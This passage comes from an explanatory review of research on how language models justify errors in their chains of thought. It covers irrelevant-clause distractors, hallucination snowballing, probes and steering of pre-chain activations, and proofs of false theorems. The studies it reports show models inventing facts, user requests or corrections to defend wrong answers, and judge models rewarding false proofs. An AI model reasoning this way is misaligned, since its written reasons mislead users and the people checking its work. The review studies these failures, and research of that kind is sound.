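Whether a chain of thought makes an irrelevant clause more damaging depends on how one measures the damage. Even the best-known figure from GSM-NoOp, a drop in accuracy of "up to 65%", is ambiguous. It matches the difference in percentage points between Phi-3-mini's 83.7% on the original GSM8K problems and its 18.0% with the irrelevant clauses. As a share of the original accuracy, the same drop is 78%.

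Let a be the accuracy without the clause and b the accuracy with it. Three common measures are

absolute drop = a − b

relative drop = (a − b) / a

odds ratio = [a / (1 − a)] / [b / (1 − b)].

The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. With a chain, Llama's odds are 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 without the clause and 0.78 / 0.22 = 3.55 with it, so the clause divides the odds by 5.36. Applying all three measures to Qu and Gomes's accuracies gives the following results.

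| Model and format | Without clause | With clause | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, direct | 24.1% | 14.0% | 10.1 points | 41.9% | 1.95 |
| Llama, chain | 95.0% | 78.0% | 17.0 points | 17.9% | 5.36 |
| Gemma, direct | 12.5% | 6.2% | 6.3 points | 50.4% | 2.16 |
| Gemma, chain | 85.9% | 55.6% | 30.3 points | 35.3% | 4.87 |

The clause does more harm when the model writes a chain of thought than when it answers directly if harm is measured by absolute drop or odds ratio, but less if it is measured by relative drop. The measures disagree in this way for both models.

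The absolute drop in accuracy is the number of extra wrong answers a user can expect per hundred problems. It is a poor measure of susceptibility because of a *floor effect*. Accuracy cannot go below zero, so a model that solves 24.1% of the clean problems when answering directly can lose at most 24.1 points. If the clause spoiled 30% of otherwise correct solutions in both formats, Llama would be equally susceptible in both, but it would lose 7.2 points when answering directly and 28.5 with a chain of thought.

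The odds ratio has no such limit at either end, and it suits the assumption that a clause raises the log-odds of an error by the same amount on every problem. But it can mislead when a model makes very few errors to begin with, because even a modest number of new ones changes the odds greatly. In the same example, with 30% of solutions spoiled in each format, the odds ratio would be 1.56 for direct answers and 9.57 for a chain.

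The relative drop comes closest to measuring how often the clause stops the model from solving a problem it could otherwise have solved. The comparison is weakened because the model solves different problems in the two formats. The quarter of the problems that Llama solves directly are probably the easier ones, with fewer operations, and an irrelevant clause may affect an easy problem differently from a hard one.

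The relative drop also depends on which version of the problem is the baseline. Using the version with the neutral clause, which contains the same number, isolates the effect of meaning. Against that baseline, Llama's relative drop is 19.5% when it answers directly and 13.1% with a chain, while Gemma's is 21.5% and 29.0%. This choice of baseline shrinks the chain's apparent advantage in Llama and reverses it in Gemma.

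To find out whether writing steps makes a model more likely to use an irrelevant clause, researchers would need to select problems that the model solves both with and without steps, then add the clause and test both formats again. Qu and Gomes's accuracy table gives only totals, so it doesn't allow this comparison. For someone choosing between the two formats, writing steps is clearly better. When the problem includes the irrelevant clause, Llama is right 78.0% of the time with steps and 14.0% without them.

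### Distractors and models trained to reason

The floor effect matters less when the compared models have similar accuracy on clean problems. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, compared models that read images with versions of the same models trained for longer reasoning. Their benchmark, Distract-Bench, contains 506 questions about charts, mathematical diagrams, everyday scenes and other images. An image generator added true but irrelevant information to each picture, and human experts checked that the correct answer had not changed.

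Qwen3-VL-8B answered 84.8% of the clean questions correctly, and its reasoning version answered 85.0%. With the distractors, accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points for the original model and 4.0 for the reasoning version. The relative drops were 1.4% and 4.7%, and the odds ratios were 1.09 and 1.33. Five reasoning models built on the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost between 8.1 and 12.8 points, compared with 6.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself. On all three measures, the distractors harmed each of the six reasoning models more than the model it came from.

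Blurring or otherwise degrading the same images did not produce this pattern. On those images, the reasoning models kept slightly more of their accuracy on average than the original models did, so they are not more fragile in general. The differences are small, and the gap between the two Qwen3 models is about 14 questions out of 506. Sun and colleagues did not ask any model for a short or direct reply, so the original models could write out steps too. The results therefore compare models with different training, not answers with and without written steps.

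The text of the answers gives some idea of how distractors do harm. The original Qwen3 model mentioned the distractor in 50.6% of its wrong answers, and its reasoning version did so in 67.7%. The original Qwen2.5 model mentioned it in 33.8%. Four of the five Qwen2.5 reasoning models had a higher share than that, and the fifth, Vision-R1, had 32.6%.

Sun and colleagues also report a "harmful reference rate", the share of all responses that both mention the distractor and are wrong. This was higher in all six reasoning models, including Vision-R1. But the rate is the error rate multiplied by the share of wrong answers that mention the distractor, so it can rise just because a model makes more mistakes. The additional mistakes account for the whole increase in Vision-R1. A mention need not be harmful either, since the original Qwen3 model mentioned the distractor in 35.0% of its correct answers.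 In some of those, it may have been explaining why the information was irrelevant.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested how distracting text affects seven reasoning models on 11 collections of tasks. They added random documents, unrelated chat history, or "hard negatives", which are passages that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Hard negatives lowered the average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 38.3%. Its score fell only from 87.7% to 83.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but from 84.0% to 33.0% on one task that required combining information from several documents.

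Their largest figure, a drop of 80.6% for a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, is so high in large part because they averaged scores with the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. This model's score on one customer-service task fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. With an ordinary average of the same 11 scores, the drop is about 45%.

The more closely a distractor resembled the question, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they were. Longer distractors did not lead to longer responses, so the amount of text doesn't fully explain the extra reasoning. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models use it to check whether the similar passage is relevant. They also put some models into an agentic workflow, where the model plans in several steps and can call tools such as a calculator. This raised accuracy on tasks without distractors but lowered it on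 tasks with them. One possible reason is that a guess based on a distractor is fed into the next planning step, but the experiment doesn't separate this from other causes, such as over-reliance on tool output. The study also didn't include models without reasoning training, so it can't show whether that training made models more likely to use distractors.

A model can take up irrelevant material without producing a longer chain of reasoning. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) added distractors to images or to the written question and tested four open reasoning models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They ranked five sampled responses to each question by length, so that harder questions would not distort the comparison. Irrelevant sentences in the question made the chains longer and less accurate. Extra objects in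 the image lowered accuracy at every length without making the chains noticeably longer.

The content of a chain predicted accuracy better than its length did. Bae and colleagues counted the visual features mentioned in each chain and found that accuracy fell as the share from the distractor rose. This correlation might arise only because a model that is distracted from the start also writes about the distractor. To test this, they blocked the model's attention to those features in the chain, and the results suggest that the written features themselves influence the answer.

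## How models justify an error they have already made

According to the premise of elaboration, a model that has used an irrelevant clause tends to give reasons for using it. These reasons may just be further mistakes, made because the model lacks the relevant knowledge. The evidence for rationalisation is stronger when a model defends an error with a claim that it rejects if asked separately.

### Snowballing after an early answer

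Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, looked for such claims in ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- *Primes.* Is a given number between 1,000 and 20,000 prime? The correct answer is always yes.
- *Senators.* Did any US senator represent a given state and attend a given college? The correct answer is always no.
- *Flights.* The prompt lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities. Can a traveller get from one given city to another? The correct answer is always no.

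Every question in a set has the same correct answer, so a model that gets one wrong has to defend its answer with a particular kind of false claim. Depending on the set, this is a pair of factors, a senator's name or a flight, all of which are easy to check.

The questions also led the models to answer too early. Like people, the models usually said yes or no before explaining. GPT-4's first token was Yes or No 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT's was 98.40% of the time. A single forward pass can't reliably test a large number for primality or trace a route through a list of flights, so the models gave an answer before they could work it out and then wrote an explanation for it.

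In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of yes-or-no questions correctly and ChatGPT 39.87%. Random guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4 strongly favoured the wrong answer. In one case it said that 10,733 is not prime and gave its factors as 3 and 3,577, whose product is actually 10,731. When asked in a new session whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, GPT-4 correctly answered no. In similar checks, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false supporting claims and ChatGPT 67%. Zhang and colleagues used the term *hallucination snowballing* for this pattern, in which a model justifies an earlier error with false claims that it can recognise as false when asked separately.

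Every claim in these checks was false, so a model that always answered no would have scored 100%. But a general lean towards no can't explain GPT-4's result, because the model had wrongly leaned towards yes on the senator and flight questions. A more serious limitation is that the new session both removed the wrong answer from the context and replaced a hard question with an easier one. To isolate the effect of the wrong answer, researchers would have to ask the same easy question with that answer still in the context.

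The false factors are still a fairly clear case of rationalisation. GPT-4 wrote them after the answer and didn't accept them when asked separately, so they are unlikely to have produced the answer. In a chain of thought, however, the reasoning comes before the answer. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step", the models' error rates were zero on the senators, at most 10% on the primes and at most 30% on the flights. GPT-4's average error rate fell from 83% to at most 13%, because the prompt postponed the answer until the model had done some work.

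In about 95% of the errors that remained, GPT-4 still snowballed, making a false claim that it could separately recognise as false. In one chain, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights out of city E, when there were only two. It then listed three, inventing a flight to city C to match that number, and relied on the invented flight in the next step.

### Support, repetition and correction

Both models are long obsolete, and it is hard to find a direct repetition of the experiment on newer ones. *MM-Snowball* (2026) extends the idea to conversations about images. An attacker asks a question that presupposes something the image doesn't show, then later asks for causes or comparisons that depend on it. A model that accepts the premise can make claims that follow logically from it but have no basis in the image. However, the attacker supplies the false premise and asks for the elaboration,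 so the test doesn't show what a model does with its own errors.

A model can also support an error just by repeating it. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) gives the example of DeepMath-Zero, a model trained for reasoning by reinforcement learning alone, which kept restating a false sentence and never reached a valid answer. The repetition kept the claim in the context but gave no reasons for it, so it doesn't count as elaboration.

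In other chains, the model makes a real attempt to correct its error. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examines how a small reasoning model, R1-7B, handles irrelevant clauses like the one about the kiwis. After using such a clause, the model typically began to check its work and tried to undo the deviation in later steps. In other cases it reached correct intermediate steps, then went back to an earlier faulty one and ended with a wrong answer. These case studies don't show which outcome is more common, but they do show that a model doesn't always elaborate on an irrelevant clause after using it.

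### Reading the answer before the chain

Snowballing begins with an answer that is already in the text. A model might also settle on an answer in its activations before it writes anything, and then write a chain of thought to fit it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four sets of questions with two possible answers: whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport was plausible, and whether a conclusion followed from some premises.

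They recorded the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the chain. From 500 training questions, they calculated the average activations for those the model went on to answer yes (μ_yes) and those it went on to answer no (μ_no). The probe is the difference between the two averages:

w = μ_yes − μ_no.

For a new question with activations x, the probe's score is the cosine of the angle between x and w, and a higher score predicts a yes. The usual measure of such a probe is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random yes case scores higher than a random no case. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

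The table averages the results over the five models. For the last column, Cox and colleagues took correct answers, replaced the finished chain with an ellipsis, and let the model answer again.

| Task | Accuracy gained from the chain | AUC before the chain | Answers changed by removing the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.996 | 7.2% |
| Social acceptability | −0.2 points | 0.996 | 0.8% |
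| Sport | 9.4 points | 0.910 | 24.0% |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.748 | 6.4% |

On the first two tasks, where the chain adds little or no accuracy, the probe predicted the eventual answer almost perfectly before the chain began. It did much worse on logical deduction, which suggests that the models worked out more of the answer in writing. Yet removing the chain on this task changed only 6.4% of the answers, possibly because the models can sometimes work out the answer in a single pass at the end. If so, an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model had already chosen it before the chain began.

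### What steered models write

Cox and colleagues also changed the activations to test whether the models use what the probe reads. At every token after the prompt, they replaced x with x + αw, where positive α pushes the model towards yes and negative α towards no. They pushed against answers the model had got right, so every changed answer was a new error. As a control, they pushed equally hard in a random direction perpendicular to w.

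Any strong push can damage reasoning, and a model reduced to guessing between two options will change about half of its answers. With random pushes, the share of changed answers levelled off at about that rate. Pushes along the direction w changed more answers than random ones for every model and task, and the gap was widest in the two largest models.

In one example, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and accepted a sentence about him that it had rejected before. Cox and colleagues call this *confabulation*, where the model states a false premise and the wrong answer follows from it. In another chain, the model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. This is *non-entailment*, where the premises are true but the answer doesn't follow from them.

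GPT-5-mini sorted a random sample of 200 chains that led to changed answers. It labelled 47 as confabulation, where the answer follows from a false premise, and 40 as non-entailment, where the answer doesn't follow from the premises. Another 108 had both faults, and it mistakenly judged the remaining 5 to be sound. Fewer than a quarter of the chains therefore gave a coherent defence of the error. On a second pass, GPT-5-mini gave 81.5% of the chains the same label. The proportions depend partly on how hard the researchers pushed, because stronger pushes produced more chains with both faults. The pushes also continued up to the final answer, and they may have changed it directly in cases such as the one about limes.

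Cox and colleagues had little success with a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe was accurate only on anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than the random control. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, got much larger effects in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied a different decision, whether to call an external tool or reply without one. A probe could predict this decision before the first token of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on two test sets, When2Call and BFCL. *Why2Speak* (2026), by contrast, reports that in a model trained to decide whether to intervene, the decision became readable only towards the end of the chain.

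The next table shows how often the strongest steering changed the decision, with 100 examples in each direction.

| Model and test set | Pushed towards a tool call | Pushed away from a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

A push of similar size in an unrelated direction changed no decisions. Qwen3-4B was harder to steer with its written reasoning switched off, and the rates fell to between 18% and 29%. Written steps may therefore strengthen an early leaning towards one decision. But Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the push at every token the model wrote, so a longer chain received more pushes, which could also explain the difference.

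The arguments in the chains of thought changed with the direction of steering. In one example, the user asked to hear "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that it couldn't play music. When steered towards a tool call, it wrote the same thing, then added that the user might want the volume tool, and set the volume to 100.

GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each sorted the responses into six categories. They agreed on the category for 161 changes towards a tool call. In 108 of these, the model invented facts or wishes of the user, and in 48 it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. Of 88 changes away from a tool call, only 4 involved invention and none involved dismissing an obstacle. Most showed hesitation, wavering or a fluent argument for the other choice.

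The difference probably arises because the model has to invent something to justify a call when no suitable tool exists, whereas it can avoid a call just by asking for a missing detail. In one case, Qwen3-4B declined to look up a hair salon in Pleasanton because the user hadn't named the state. The judges knew which response the researchers had steered and in which direction, which may have influenced their labels. Even so, invented support was common mainly where the facts conflicted with the decision.

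### A planted topic and an invented correction

In these experiments the researchers kept changing the model's activations while it wrote. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, tested six reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and changed their activations only while they read the prompt. Ou recorded the activations of a model about to write a haiku about one topic, such as antibiotics, then added them to the model's activations on the last part of a prompt that asked for a haiku about another topic, such as a quark. The word "antibiotic" appeared nowhere in the prompt.

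Four of the models produced haikus that Ou could score, and 95 of the 96 haikus were about the planted topic. Ou then added a warning to the prompt: a vague remark that something was off, an instruction to reread the request, or a sentence that named the real topic. With a warning in the prompt, only 3% to 4% of the haikus were about the real topic alone, though some covered both.

The warnings did change the chains. The more directly the prompt contradicted the planted topic, the more often one 7-billion-parameter model invented a mistake or change of mind by the user to explain the discrepancy. Such stories appeared in 8% of the model's chains after the vague remark, 33% after the instruction to reread, and 46% after the sentence that named the real topic. When told that the real topic was a quark, for example, the model wrote that the user had first asked for a quark but "then corrected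 themselves and said antibiotics", although the user had made no such correction.

Even so, 71% of the warned chains just asserted the planted topic without a story. The figures come from 72 chains, 24 for each warning. A human coder agreed with the AI judge on 21 of the 24 chains that both labelled, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

Ou planted the topic, so the user's supposed correction can't be the real reason for the haiku. But if the altered activations resemble a second request, guessing that the user changed their mind is a sensible way to explain the conflict, rather than a defence of either request. Ou tested an ordinary conflict of this kind by writing the second topic into the prompt. When a warning then named the first topic, the model switched to it in 6 of 8 cases, so it abandoned a written request much more readily than a planted one. Ou concludes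 that the planted topic acts as a belief rather than as misread input, but the intervention could also simply be stronger than any text.

### Beliefs that shape reasons and beliefs that override them

A belief can affect an answer through the reasons the model writes or in spite of them. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, separated these two routes with the formula

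P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B).

Q is the question, R the written reasoning, A the final answer, and B the model's existing belief about the answer. The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability that the model writes this reasoning and then this answer. The first factor on the right is the probability of the reasoning, and the second is the probability of the answer given that reasoning.

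The equation is a rule of probability and holds whether or not models are biased. It is useful because B appears in both factors. In the kiwi problem, suppose B is a bias towards subtracting the five small kiwis. If B acts through the first factor, the model writes that growers discard small fruit and so answers 185. If B acts through the second, the model correctly writes that small kiwis still count but answers 185 anyway. The first case corresponds to what Cox and colleagues call confabulation, and the second to what they call non-entailment.

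Nobody can observe B directly, so Wan and colleagues estimated it from the probabilities that a model gives each option when it answers without reasoning. They measured the strength of the belief by normalised entropy,

H = −(1 / log n) × Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ,

where n is the number of options and Pᵢ is the probability of option i. A model that gives two options 50% each has H = 1, while a split of 95% to 5% gives H = 0.29. A low value therefore means a strong belief. The models were Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B, all of which are small and were not trained as reasoning models.

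The main analysis used Mistral-7B on everyday-knowledge questions. When the model's belief was strong, it wrote shorter reasoning chains, devoted a larger share of them to the favoured option, and gave fewer reasons against the others. The chains also supported its original answer more often. When the model was confidently wrong, most of the errors arose in the reasoning itself rather than from an answer that didn't follow from it. This suggests that belief has its effect mainly by shaping the reasoning.

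These results are correlations, and they have a simpler explanation. An easy question can produce both a confident direct answer and a short, one-sided chain, because the other options have little to support them. The direct answer and the chain also draw on the same knowledge, so they can agree even if neither influences the other.

Wan and colleagues partly separated a model's beliefs from its reasoning by giving it a chain that another model had written. Each chain contained enough information to support an answer, but a different one from what the reading model would have given directly. Models with strong beliefs followed the chain 38% to 51% of the time, and models with weak beliefs followed it 57% to 83% of the time. Because the reading model had not written the reasons, its belief could affect only whether it followed them. A strong belief can therefore override reasons as well as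 shape them, although a model might also be right to distrust another model's chain.

### Proofs of false theorems

Mathematical proofs give a stricter test of elaboration, because every step of a proof should support the conclusion. If the theorem is false, any apparent proof must contain at least one error. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) contains 504 false theorems adapted from problems in 2025 mathematics competitions. GPT-5-mini used each problem's solution to write a plausible false version, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist revised or discarded the results. For example, one original problem asked for the difference between the largest and smallest area of a hexagon, and the altered version asked for a proof that the difference is 40.

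A response counted as a failure if the model didn't notice the flaw and wrote a proof of the false statement. Failure rates among the ten models ranged from 29.0% for GPT-5 to 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Three runs of GPT-5-mini voted on each response, and their verdicts matched human labels in 95% of a sample of 250.

Many of these failures may come from a lack of ability, but a model that can prove the true theorem can still defend the false one. On proof problems, GPT-5 defended the false version 47.7% of the time when it couldn't solve the original and 21.5% when it could. GPT-OSS-120B failed at almost the same rate in both cases, 43.2% and 42.4%. Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement first cut its failure rate by 34.1 points, so it could detect many of the flaws it normally missed.

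In the main test, the user supplied the false statement and asked for a proof, so the models may have been deferring to the user rather than defending a claim of their own. To test self-justification more closely, Petrov and colleagues asked each model to propose a new theorem, replaced its reply with a false theorem from their collection, and then asked it to prove "its" theorem. The failure rate rose by up to 15.6 points. The models had not made the error themselves, and the user still asked for a proof, but the increase suggests that models are less likely to reject a false statement when it appears in their own earlier reply.

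### Consistency, early commitment and training

The simplest explanation for these results is that the models keep their output consistent with earlier text. Language models learn to continue text, and an explanation that follows the word "No" usually gives reasons for a no. This fits the false factors, the invented third flight, and the higher failure rate on theorems that seem to be the model's own. It also fits the improvement that Zhang and colleagues saw when the models reasoned before answering, since the text then contained no earlier answer to justify.

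Alternatively, the error may already be present in the model's activations before it starts writing, and those activations may produce both the answer and its justification. The probes show that this is possible, and the steering experiments show that changing those activations can change both the answer and the reasons. An experiment can separate the two explanations by varying the text and the activations independently, as in the following table.

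| Change to a chain that defends an error | If the text sustains the error | If an earlier commitment sustains it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the chain but keep the question | The error becomes less common | The error remains |
| Keep the chain but reverse the early lean in the activations | The error remains | The error becomes less common |

Cox and colleagues' ellipsis test makes the first of these changes. Their models kept at least 80% of their answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, which supports early commitment. However, they tested only correct answers, which a model can often recover from the question alone. They also found that substituting a wrong chain changed answers more often than removing the chain did, so the text also has some influence. Their steering experiment does not make the second change in the table, because the model wrote a new chain while they steered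 it. To explain how models defend errors, researchers would need to make both changes to chains that ended in a wrong answer.

Training might explain either habit. A reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't penalise bad reasoning behind a right answer. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) links such rewards to more frequent false claims, but cites evidence that a complete training process can make such claims less frequent. Rewards for convincing solutions could do more direct harm. When Petrov and colleagues had two Qwen models choose the best of four attempts at a false theorem, the models often preferred a false proof to a response that identified the flaw. A developer who used such a model to assign rewards would be rewarding false proofs.

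Some training data also consists of rationalisations by design. Developers often have questions with verified answers but no worked solutions, so they show a model the answer and ask it to write a chain that leads there. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly the visible answer guides such a chain. At each token, they compared the model's uncertainty about the next token with and without access to the answer:

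anchoring = average of [H(next token | Q, R so far) − H(next token | Q, A, R so far)].

Here H is ordinary entropy, without the normalisation that Wan and colleagues used. A large difference means the answer influences the text at every step, even if its words never appear. Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end removed some of the answer's words from the chain but increased this dependence. Writing an abstract plan first, with steps such as "calculate the ratio" and no values, reduced both the dependence and the number of answer words in the chain. Models trained on chains written from such plans scored up to 10 points higher than models trained on chains that hid the answer.

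That result concerns accuracy and doesn't show that models trained on rationalised chains learn to defend their own mistakes. Ou's experiment weakly suggests that training matters, because a model without reasoning training showed only a faint effect in a small sample. To test this directly, researchers could train copies of one model on the same problems, rewarding some for correct answers, some for solutions that a judge finds convincing, and some for finding their own errors. They would then put the same false step into each copy's chain and count how often the copy defended it in the next sentences.

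## Whether longer reasoning corrects a wrong belief or defends it

In the steering experiments, researchers held a wrong belief in place from outside. Entrenchment, the fourth premise, is about wrong beliefs that a model forms by itself and has many chances to drop. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) followed such beliefs through long, unedited chains of thought. Its benchmark has 125 spatial CAPTCHAs, puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. At each step the model sees a screenshot, reasons about it, and clicks or drags. When it clicks "Verify", the page checks its answer once. People solved 94.1% of the puzzles, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1%.

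### Wrong beliefs in 293 failed attempts

Ding and colleagues collected all the failed attempts of three open-weight models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B, on one version of each puzzle. The median attempt contained 11,600 tokens of reasoning. For each attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the "decisive wrong belief", the misreading or false assumption that caused the failure, and recorded how far the failing model got in correcting it.

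In 68% of attempts, the belief appeared within the first two steps. By the end of those steps, the median attempt had used 18% of its reasoning tokens. The next table shows what happened to the belief. Each row is a subset of the row above.

| How far the model got | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned the belief | 262 | 89.4% |
| Worked out the right alternative | 58 | 19.8% |
| Gave up the wrong belief | 22 | 7.5% |
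| Ended with the correct belief | 19 | 6.5% |

The first row counts a model as having "questioned" its belief even if it only listed the right alternative among other untested options. The second row is stricter, requiring the model to state the correct answer, or most of the solution, as its own conclusion and support it with an observation or a calculation. Even then, 36 of the 58 attempts kept the wrong belief. Almost all of the 19 corrections came only after the screen had shown that the puzzle could no longer be solved.

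In one puzzle, a red crate moves across stacked blocks and the player has to tap the block where it lands. Kimi K3 first concluded that the crate would land on a teal block. It then correctly calculated that the crate would land on a blue one and wrote "CONCLUSION FLIPS". Finally, it argued from a wrong estimate of the blocks' heights that the answer was teal, and tapped teal.

In 74% of the failures, the model described something that supported its belief but was not on the screen. In 66%, it relied on an invented rule about how such puzzles work. For example, Qwen3.8-Max had to choose three toys standing behind a red cylinder. It wrote that a purple ball seemed to rest on top of the cylinder, and that leaving the ball out would give exactly three toys. It then wrote that "in these toy CAPTCHAS, stacking doesn't happen", chose the ball and failed. Nothing in the puzzle supports this rule,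 which the model used to dismiss evidence it had already described. The sentence about growers in the invented kiwi chain plays a similar role.

Invented observations appeared in 86% of the 36 attempts that worked out the right answer and rejected it, compared with 55% of the 31 that never questioned the wrong one. They appeared in 58% of the shortest quarter of attempts and 85% of the longest quarter. Ding and colleagues conclude that long reasoning defends a wrong belief instead of checking it against the screenshot.

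### What a sample of failures leaves out

A model that corrects its belief in time will usually solve the puzzle, so its attempt won't be among the failures. This is a form of the selection problem, but here we can calculate how large the effect could be. The three models made 375 attempts, of which 82 succeeded. If none of the successes began with a wrong belief, the models corrected 19 of 293, or 6.5%. If all of them did, the models corrected 101 of 375, or 27%. The true figure lies between these, so failing to correct a decisive error was common in these models even on the most favourable assumption. The analysis follows only one belief per attempt, chosen because it caused the failure, so it leaves out any other mistakes the models made and fixed.

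The increase with length is weaker evidence than it looks. An attempt counts if it contains at least one invented observation, and a longer chain has more room for one. Suppose that a model invents observations at a constant rate r per token. The chance that a chain of L tokens contains none is

e^(−rL).

To lower this chance from 42% to 15%, the chain has to be about 2.2 times as long (ln 0.15 / ln 0.42). The gap in length between the shortest and longest quarters was probably larger than that, since the longest attempt ran to about 202,000 tokens. Invented observations may therefore have been less frequent per token in longer chains.

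Difficulty could also explain part of the increase, because Ding and colleagues compared chains across different puzzles, while Bae and colleagues compared chains for the same question. A cluttered scene may make a model both reason for longer and misread what it sees.

Some of the invented observations may not be defences. Most often, the model looked at the screen again and repeated its first misreading. In a maze puzzle, Qwen3.8-Max twice reported an open path where there was a wall. A model that misreads a wall once is likely to misread it again, even if it is checking its answer rather than defending it. The invented rule about stacked toys is better evidence of rationalisation, because the model had already seen the ball correctly.

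Another limitation is that Claude Opus 5.5 was given the correct solution and the cause of each failure before it labelled the reasoning. This may have made the wrong belief easier to find and made doubts expressed in the reasoning look weaker. One of the researchers reviewed 50 labelled attempts and agreed with 92% of the labels, but did not label the attempts independently.

### More effort on the same puzzles

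Ding and colleagues also ran four models on the same 125 puzzles at every available level of reasoning effort. This is a better test of the effect of reasoning length because the puzzles don't change.

| Model | Solved at lowest effort | Solved at highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.6% | 74.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 28.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.2% | 83.2% |

The fourth model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, stayed between 29.6% and 33.6% at all levels. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 56 more puzzles at its highest setting than at its lowest, which would be hard to explain if longer reasoning mainly entrenched early mistakes. The model may have corrected more wrong beliefs, or it may have formed fewer of them by studying the screenshot for longer before settling on an answer.

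Comparing different models gives the opposite impression, because those that wrote more tended to solve fewer puzzles (r = −0.75 across ten models at medium effort). GPT-6 Astra used an average of 319 thinking tokens per attempt. Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved only 32.0% of the puzzles, though it ran at high effort because it has no medium setting. But the models also differ in many other ways, so this correlation can't show how extra reasoning affects any one of them.

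Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model than Kimi K3, on 55,000 correct solutions to other versions of the puzzles. It then solved 33.1% without writing any reasoning, about the same share as Kimi K3. This suggests that Kimi K3 may have lacked an ability that reasoning could not supply, such as reading the scene. A model that can't read the scene has little information to correct a wrong belief with, however long it reasons.

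### The Martingale Score

Researchers can identify a wrong belief in TuringSpace because every puzzle has a known answer. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure that also works on questions without known answers. The measure tests whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change.

Let b_prior be the probability that a claim receives at one point in the reasoning, b_posterior the probability it receives later, and Δb = b_posterior − b_prior. The reasoning has the *martingale property* if, for every starting probability p,

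E[Δb | b_prior = p] = 0.

E means the average over many claims. Some claims that start at 70% will rise and others will fall, but their average afterwards should still be 70%. To measure departures from this, He and colleagues fit a straight line,

Δb = β₁ × b_prior + β₀ + ε,

where ε is the part of the change that the line doesn't explain. The Martingale Score M is the ordinary least-squares estimate of the slope β₁:

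M = Σ(Δbᵢ − mean Δb)(b_prior,ᵢ − mean b_prior) / Σ(b_prior,ᵢ − mean b_prior)².

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Claim | Belief before | Belief after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.42 | +0.02 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 |

The average starting belief is 0.5 and the average change is 0. The numerator is 0.03 − 0.002 − 0.002 + 0.03 = 0.056 and the denominator is 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.20, so M = 0.28. The positive score means beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low.

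Predictable drift is a fault even when the belief is true. Suppose a model gives 70% to each of 100 claims, and 70 of them are true. It then reasons further, finds no new evidence, and raises them all to 90%. It has moved closer to the truth on 70 claims and further from it on 30. Its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), worsens from 0.21 to 0.25, which it could have scored by answering 50% every time. The drift looks like progress on any one of the true claims, but the model would have drifted the same way if that claim had been false.

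He and colleagues call a positive score "belief entrenchment". The score doesn't test whether the supporting text caused the drift, so it doesn't quite measure entrenchment in the sense of the fourth premise. It can also miss stubbornness completely, because M is zero if the model never changes its confidence in any claim.

A positive score can also have a harmless cause. A model may start too cautiously, assigning a probability of 60% to claims when its knowledge justifies 80%, and then reach 80% by reasoning. Whether the drift is harmful therefore depends on how it affects accuracy.

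### Which models and tasks showed drift

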